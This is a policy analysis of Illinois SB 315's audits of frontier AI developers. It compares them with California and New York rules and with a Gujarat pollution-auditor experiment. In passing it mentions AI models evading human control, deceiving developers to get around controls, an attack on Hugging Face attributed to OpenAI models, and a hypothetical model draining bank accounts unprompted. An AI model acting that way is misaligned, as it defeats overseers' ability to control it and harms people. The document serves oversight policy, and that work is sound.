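The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". A company qualifies if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes later training, such as fine-tuning. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a model above this threshold but had almost no revenue would not need an audit.

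The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) requires each of these companies to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and handles risks from models that only its own staff use.

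The auditor checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act. The company must also publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But most of the detail an auditor can check comes from the framework, which the company writes itself. The Act lists topics for the framework without setting a minimum level of safety, so a company can make its audit easier by promising little, as large platforms can in the EU. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

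The audit does not cover the Act's separate rules on reporting safety incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers. Auditors will still see some of the incident handling, because the framework has to describe it.

### Independence, access and publication

The company chooses and pays the auditor, and does not need the state's approval for its choice. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Unlike the EU's rules for large platforms, the Act sets no waiting period before the auditor can sell the company other services and no limit on how many years the company can use the same auditor.

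The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. For security reasons, the company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. These limits make sense for a document that describes weak points in the company's security, but an auditor who could not keep notes would find it hard to defend a critical conclusion a year later.

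The Act does not mention querying a model or interviewing staff, though an auditor could argue that an adequate audit needs both. It also does not specify an assurance level, so a few weeks of comparing documents might satisfy the law.

The auditor's report must describe and explain any material deviations from the requirements and include any recommendations for improvement. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have real authority. The report has to list who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they reviewed, which should let readers judge the audit itself.

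Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must put a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The company can make the same redactions if officials ask to see the report. This is odd, because these officials have to enforce the law, and the Act already exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests.

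### What a "material deviation" leads to

Suppose a company's framework promises to test every new model for the ability to evade human control before the company's own staff use it widely. In 2028 the company builds eight such models but tests only six, to meet a deadline. The auditor calls this a material deviation, reports the company's explanation, and recommends that someone outside the research team approve each model before wide use. The company receives the report on 1 March 2029 and publishes it by 31 March.

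The Act requires nothing more of the company, which does not have to follow the recommendation, reply to it or test the two models. A large platform in the EU, by contrast, has a month to respond to its auditor's recommendations. Only the Illinois attorney general can sue for a penalty under the Act, and the attorney general would have to prove that the company broke its framework. The violation would be the skipped tests, and the auditor's finding would be useful evidence of it.

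The Act lists the failures that can lead to a penalty, and an unfavourable audit is not among them. The table shows how that list applies to several things an auditor might report.

| What the auditor reports | Can the attorney general seek a penalty? |
|---|---|
| The company broke its own framework | Yes |
| The company misled the public about catastrophic risk | Yes, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith |
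| The company withheld documents the auditor needed | Possibly, if a court decides that the required audit did not take place |
| The company did not review its framework that year | Only if the framework itself promised a review |
| The framework is weak, but the company followed it | No |
| Internal controls are poor, but the company broke no rule | No |

If an auditor reports that a company isn't following its framework, it becomes riskier for the company to keep telling customers that it is. That claim may be a false statement, which is a separate violation, and the company would have trouble arguing that the claim was reasonable after the auditor's report.

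The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, those penalties equal 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for a general-purpose model developer with the same revenue would be about $600 million.

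The same penalty limits apply to a company that skips the audit. A moderately thorough frontier audit could cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty might be no more than the price of the audit. Few companies are likely to skip it, since refusing would be embarrassing and a second refusal could cost $3 million. But the penalties alone give a rich company little reason to commission a thorough audit instead of a superficial one.

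From January 2027, a large frontier developer will need a current disclosure statement on file, naming its owners and contacts, before it can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Illinois could have given the audits more force by requiring developers to pass one before filing, but it did not.

### What California and New York require instead

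Illinois used the same template as California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both of those laws require large frontier developers to report on new models and to publish a framework that must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this requires a company to describe its own policy, not to hire an auditor. Advocates had wanted more in both states, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

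| Law | Main start date | Yearly outside audit | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No | 15 days | $1 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Yes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

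All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

California's SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can then check. This approach has a reasonable basis. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that lawmakers who act early may lock in bad rules because AI changes so quickly, while those who wait may act too late. However, officials without an auditor's access see mainly what the company has written about itself.

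### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, one of the two laws of September 2026, requires California's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor registers by paying a fee and submitting its contact details, any accreditations and a description of its methods. It does not have to prove its skill, and the agency's website must state that California does not endorse the auditor.

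California's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not examine their own work, and they may not take on a client if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same matters in the previous 12 months. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit but can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made the auditor wait a year.

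Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of these conflict rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

An auditor's report must describe its limitations, including anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access. This would help a reader notice, for instance, that the auditor had never queried the company's newest model. But AB 1405 does not require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the audited company, so any duty to publish it would have to come from another law.

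Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate. After giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor that lost its registration could no longer sell these audits in California. Illinois has no similar sanction, since the penalties in SB 315 apply to developers and not to auditors who approve them carelessly.

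California does not generally require companies to have their AI audited, so the registry may have little to regulate at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, explains that the aim was to let the state identify and oversee reliable auditors if a later law required audits. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects more rules to follow and predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit".

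### How SB 813 lost its legal protection for developers

The other Californian law, SB 813, covers auditors that the state designates as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty starts, the Government Operations Agency must set out how auditors can apply, what criteria they must meet, and when it will suspend or end a designation. The grounds it must consider for doing so include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, does not require any company to use an IVO.

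The first version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued the developer of a certified model over an injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant showed otherwise.

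If an AI agent that runs factory machinery injures a worker, the worker in an ordinary negligence case has to show that the developer was careless. Under the first version of SB 813, the worker would also have had to overcome the presumption created by the certificate, probably with evidence from inside the company.

The presumption would have encouraged companies to undergo outside examination without legally requiring it. It would also have given a bad finding a clear consequence, because certifiers would have had to decertify models that did not meet their requirements, and the developer would then have lost the protection. A developer worried about lawsuits might have cared more about losing that protection than about a $1 million penalty.

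But the injured worker would have borne the harm from a certifier's mistakes. A developer could have looked for the most lenient certifier, and a court might have trusted a certificate based on a few weeks of testing. Frontier audits cannot yet rule out deliberate concealment, which is a good reason not to give certificates so much legal weight, at least until certifiers have a record that a court can examine.

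Legislators removed the presumption and later dropped a plan for a state commission on AI standards. The final law provides only that an audit performed to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. In the factory case, the developer could present its audit, and the worker could respond that the auditor had never tested the agent with machinery.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected to the bill even though the audits would be voluntary. It wrote to the bill's author that companies might feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. It wanted the law to state that a company's decision not to use an IVO could not by itself prove negligence. It also complained that the bill did not explain who decides which standards count, and did not require applicants to have a minimum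 amount of experience or to prove that their methods work.

The complaint about standards is fair, because the final law still does not explain how the state identifies a standard. The alliance also argued that California should decide where it needs audits before it designates auditors. This argument is less persuasive now that Illinois has set a date. If every state waited for mature auditors before writing rules, and auditors waited for rules before investing in staff, there might be very few rules or auditors in 2028.

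### The ASSURE Act and state-assigned evaluators

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act. This much stronger bill would amend SB 53 and place state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers. Unlike METR's team at Anthropic, these evaluators would not need the company's invitation.

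The bill would also require developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. California's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or obtain information about one. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), these could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. An evaluator who found a serious danger could then report it to an authority that could act at once. Under Illinois's SB 315, the attorney general can only sue for money.

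The ASSURE Act would also change the definition of a large frontier developer. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) gives a threshold of $100 million a year in spending on frontier research and development, so a start-up with an enormous model and no sales would now be covered. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would also lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations. This would cover smaller models, which may be as capable as older, larger ones if developers have learned to train more efficiently.

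The bill is partly meant to fix a gap in incident reporting. Bauer-Kahan's office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required developers to report any of the past year's incidents, including the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face. The companies volunteered most of what is publicly known about them. Illinois may have the same gap, because its law generally makes a loss of control reportable only after a death, an injury or another catastrophic harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The ASSURE Act would cover incidents like those of the summer and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

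A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among safety work, research and serving customers, and would require independent verification of the figures. The figures would give auditors something more definite to check than a company's description of its own safety culture.

California's attorney general is sponsoring both bills. According to Mowshowitz, they follow a November report from Governor Gavin Newsom's administration and go further in places. Mowshowitz strongly supports the ASSURE Act but expects legislators to fix technical problems in it. Legislators changed SB 813 almost completely before it passed, so they could also reduce the powers in the ASSURE Act.

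### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Illinois lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, while the ASSURE Act would have the state assign evaluators. The best evidence on whether this difference matters comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

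Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams also repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

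Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent, and many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories they audited also reduced pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the cuts came mainly from the worst polluters.

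Factories were assigned to the new system at random, so the experiment is strong evidence that how a state selects, pays and checks auditors can affect both their honesty and the conduct of the companies they audit. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the factories under the new system got all the changes together.

Illinois could easily copy parts of the package. The state already charges large frontier developers fees to cover the cost of administering SB 315, and it could collect the money to pay auditors in the same way. It could also repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks, which would give auditors who knew about it a good reason to be careful. If an auditor reports that a company passed 50 checks and five of those results are false, a state team that repeats ten of the 50 at random has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the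 false ones.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many auditors, while only a handful of companies are likely to meet Illinois's thresholds, and choosing randomly between two or three qualified auditors would change little. A developer would also have to reveal its most valuable secrets to an auditor it had not chosen.

Smoke is much easier to measure than the risk that a model will evade human control. In Gujarat, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A state team could similarly check whether a developer ran a promised test on a certain date, but two competent evaluators might disagree for good reasons about whether the test showed that the model was safe. Paying auditors centrally would make them more willing to report bad news but would not improve their methods.

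The factories also faced harsher penalties than AI developers do in Illinois. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. It usually reserved these penalties for extreme polluters, which may explain why those factories made most of the cuts in pollution. If Illinois improved its auditors' incentives but kept its small penalties, audit reports might become more truthful without making companies much safer.

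### Finding enough qualified auditors

Latham & Watkins expects few auditors to meet the Illinois requirements at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may not understand frontier models, while AI safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or may be too close to the companies. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now and suggests that cybersecurity auditors could learn the skills they lack before 2028.

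A shortage of qualified auditors could weaken the audits even if every auditor is honest. The few qualified groups could end up auditing several competitors at once, and a developer could reasonably claim that it had no alternative to an auditor it already knew well. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. Standards could help newcomers learn the work, but could also exclude some of them if California or Illinois set the entry requirements too high.

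The cost of testing can also constrain auditors. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The model came from the same family as those involved in the attack. SB 315 allows a developer to pay for an auditor's services, and free access might count as part of that payment. But a ban on financial interests does not address an auditor's dependence on the developer when it cannot afford to run its own tests.

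### Audit reports as evidence in lawsuits

Private citizens cannot sue under SB 315, but the Act leaves their rights under other laws intact. Because the redacted reports will be public, litigants might use them in negligence cases that do not involve the attorney general.

Suppose the developer that skipped two tests in 2028 later releases one of those models, and in 2030 the model empties a company's bank accounts without being told to. The company could cite the auditor's report to show that the developer knew about the missing test and released the model anyway. The company would still have to prove that the test would probably have revealed the fault. If it won $40 million in damages, the finding would have cost the developer far more than the Act's maximum penalty.

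This possibility makes the publication duty stronger than it looks, but it could also make the reports less candid. A developer's lawyers may press the auditor to call a problem an "opportunity for improvement" instead of a material deviation, or may claim that the most damaging paragraph is a trade secret. The Act exempts auditor's notes held by officials from public-records requests, but it does not protect the notes from a court order in a private lawsuit.

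Employees may also hesitate to speak frankly with the auditor. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it does not list the auditor. Another whistleblower law might protect an engineer who told the auditor about the skipped tests, but the engineer might want to ask a lawyer first.

### The possibility of federal preemption

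A federal law could replace the state audits or block them. Under SB 315, the Illinois agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that imposes substantially equivalent or stricter requirements, and developers can then comply with the federal rules instead. Those rules must include independent audits of both catastrophic-risk assessment and incident reporting, so the voluntary federal review of new models that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would not be enough by itself. A developer that chose to follow the federal rules and then broke them would also violate the Illinois law.

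The greater threat to the audits is a federal law that blocks them. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft not formally introduced in Congress by early December 2026, would override for three years state and local laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that the draft could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI development. It might also affect Illinois's law, though the state could argue that checking whether a company keeps its published promises does not regulate how it develops models. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027 and the courts applied it to SB 315, Illinois could not enforce its audit requirement until March 2030.
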